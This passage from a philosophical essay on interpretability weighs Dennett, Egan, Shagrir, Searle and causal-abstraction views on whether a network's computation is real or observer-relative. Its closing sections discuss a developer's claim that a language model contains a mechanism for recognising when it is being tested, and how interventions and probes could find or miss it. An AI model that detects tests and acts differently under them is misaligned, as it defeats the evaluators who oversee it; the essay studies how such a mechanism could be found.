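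Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a decomposition should be judged by how well it matches the network's "real" structure. They point out that a neuron's firing can be one step in a large mechanism and also have its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. This example supports their view when decompositions differ in level of detail, but not when two algorithms at the same level imply different next steps.

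### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) sought a mild realism about beliefs by comparing them with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a piece of matter, but physicists find it useful. Dennett also defined his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is just as precisely defined, but scientists have no use for it. Similarly, every direction in a network's activation space is well defined, but most are probably useless.

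For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one ever finds that description. Prediction also depends on patterns, because pure randomness can't be predicted. His example is a frame of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some dots wrong. A full list takes 900 bits. Saying "five bars" and listing the exceptions takes about −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits per dot if a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong. That comes to 73 bits when 1% are wrong and 730 bits when 25% are. At 50% it comes to 900 bits, which is no shorter than the full list, so there is no longer a pattern.

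Dennett adds that a short description has to belong to a general system. Someone could transmit one frame as just the letter F, but a system with a name for every possible frame would need names of up to 900 bits. The same reasoning applies to Putnam's rock, because the list that pairs the rock's states with an automaton's states is as long as the history it is supposed to summarise. The look-up table in Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't shorten the description either, if we count the table's own length.

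Dennett thinks a pattern is by definition something that someone could recognise, so his view still involves observers. But he says that patterns only other creatures could perceive "would be there all along".

He also says that any description shorter than the full list describes a real pattern, so the same data can contain several. For the network that confuses a smile with a smirk, both "same expression" and the longer rule that includes the exception describe real patterns, so the criterion doesn't determine whether the network's answer is a mistake. A bigger limitation is that a short description of a network's outputs may reveal nothing about how it produces them. The data have to include the results of interventions to be evidence about mechanisms.

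### The function and the gloss

Frances Egan distinguishes what a system computes from what its states are about. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes her as a realist about the first and an anti-realist about the second. On her account, a computational theory groups physical states into vehicles, the items the system processes, pairs them with mathematical values, and specifies which mathematical function the system computes. Ordinary content, such as "there is a cow", is not part of the theory, and Egan calls it an "explanatory gloss". As she explains in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, talk of representing and misrepresenting is useful because it fits how people already think about cognition, but the theory can explain a system's success without it. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts her distinction but thinks that the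 relation between mathematical and cognitive content shows how a perceiver is related to its environment.

The view fits the Othello network well. The function relating a piece's colour, its owner and the player to move is part of the theory, and the word "mine" is a gloss.

Shagrir doubts that computation can be separated from content in this way. He describes a gate that can be read as computing either OR or AND, connected to a mechanical arm. If high voltages represent pressure on the arm's gripping surface, the OR reading explains when the arm moves; if low voltages represent it, the AND reading does. If content determines which function the gate computes, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

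This choice is only a matter of notation when the gate is inside a language model, where the tokens' meanings are fixed. But Shagrir also points out that there is more than one way to group physical states into vehicles. In a network, this is the problem of choosing a mapping, and Egan's distinction doesn't solve it.

### Labels, partitions and grain

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* is about consciousness, but its distinction between interpretation and implementation applies more widely. Interpretation means assigning labels, while implementation is a matter of how the system's states cause one another. The paper separates three things that people do when they identify a computation:

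- They assign labels, such as "1" or "red". Relabelling changes nothing that the system does, so a label can't be false of it.
- They choose a partition, which means a boundary for the system, a set of variables and a set of possible interventions. A partition can be wrong, because the effects it predicts may not occur.
- They find the grain, or level of detail. One way is to choose the level at which interventions on the present state tell us most about the next one. Given a partition and a measure like this, the system's own behavior determines the answer.

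The paper concedes the first to Searle and attributes the third to the system, provided that evidence has constrained the choice of partition. It acknowledges that nothing inside a system selects the partition, and that different measures can favor finer or coarser partitions.

Lerchner argues that choosing which interventions to allow already amounts to inventing an alphabet for the system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* replies that an experiment can refute a choice of interventions but not a choice of alphabet. This reply holds for the failed search for the carry in column addition, where the predicted effects seldom occurred. But it doesn't hold for Sutter and colleagues' translations, because the three-gate algorithm and the counting algorithm each come with a partition whose predictions are all correct. Interventions can't settle which partition to choose unless researchers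 also restrict the translations.

### What a defender of Searle can still say

Anyone who accepts causal tests has to give up the wall that runs WordStar, along with the idea that one interpretation is as good as another. A more modest argument remains:

1. Interventions show that a network's parts respond as an algorithm predicts.
2. To say that the network computes something is to say more than this. It implies that some states are symbols and that some outputs are correct and others mistaken.
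3. The causal pattern doesn't supply these standards. People supply them, through engineering conventions, training targets and their own purposes.
4. So researchers discover the pattern, but its being a computation is relative to people.

The network that confuses a smile with a smirk is good evidence for the third premise, because the people who set the task also set the standard that makes its answer a mistake.

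The second premise is the weak one, because Geiger and colleagues define implementation without mentioning symbols or standards of correctness. A defender of Searle can reply that this isn't what "compute" means, but then the dispute is about the meaning of a word. A better reply is to ask who decides which translations are suitable, since that decision affects which algorithms count as implemented. But the choice needn't be arbitrary, because researchers can look for evidence about which encodings later layers use.

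### When two interpretations both succeed

Suppose that one analyst attributes the three-gate algorithm to a network and another attributes the counting algorithm to it. Each has a translation, and every interchange intervention has the effect that each predicts. The views disagree about whether both analysts can be right:

| View | Can both interpretations be correct? |
|---|---|
| Realism with a unique ur-explanation | No. At most one matches it. |
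| Realism about causal structure only | Yes, as two descriptions of one structure, but not as rival accounts of the route from input to output. |
| Pragmatism | Yes, if they tie on the chosen queries. |
| Dennett's real patterns | Yes, if each shortens the description even when the length of its translation counts. |
| Egan's gloss | Yes, if they differ only in what the variables are about. These two differ in the functions themselves, so the view needs a further rule for grouping states. |
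| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Yes, if they differ only in labels. These two differ in their partitions, and interventions have not separated them. |
| Observer-relativity | Yes. Both patterns exist, and neither is a computation apart from someone's treating it as one. |

The two interpretations are compatible if the analysts state them in full. Under a first translation, the network responds to swaps as the three-gate algorithm predicts, and under a second, it responds as the counting algorithm predicts. The interpretations conflict when each analyst leaves out the translation and claims "this is how the network gets its answer". That claim rules out the other algorithm, and the swaps don't justify ruling it out.

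Other evidence might distinguish the two interpretations, such as a finding that the later layers compare two values on ordinary runs and never count anything. A realist can reasonably expect further experiments of this kind to settle many disputes. But if no possible experiment could distinguish the two, a realist who insists that only one is correct is making a claim that no evidence could refute. This fits badly with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own requirement that explanations be falsifiable.

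### Saying that a model contains a mechanism

Suppose a developer reports that a language model contains a mechanism for recognising when someone is testing it. On any of these views, the developer would begin with much the same experiments, intervening on the proposed mechanism, trying new kinds of prompt and comparing the results with those from random networks. The choice of view matters more after these experiments.

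If two interpretations fit equally well, a realist will look for an experiment that separates them. A pragmatist will first ask whether the difference matters for the purpose at hand. Suppose a developer only wants to stop a behavior, and both interpretations predict that removing a direction will stop it. The developer can remove the direction without choosing between them. If the interpretations give different predictions for unfamiliar prompts, the developer needs to know which is right.

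The views also affect how to read a negative result. If a search using linear translations finds no such mechanism, a pragmatist will report that no linear explanation did well on the queries. A realist will add that the mechanism may still exist in another form. Neither should conclude from this search alone that the model can't recognise tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness and the framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are both relative to a set of inputs, so either could miss a mechanism that is inactive on those inputs. A model-level explanation may also miss something that happens only when the model works with tools or other models.

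*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against measuring one thing and claiming another. The warning applies whichever view the developer holds. For example, a probe that detects test prompts doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A defender of Searle would object mainly to the wording of an interpretation, which does not affect how the model behaves. "The model checks whether this is a test" attributes a meaningful step to the network, while "this direction has a high value on test prompts, and lowering it changes the answers" describes only a pattern and its effects. The second description is safer because it goes no further than the experimental results.
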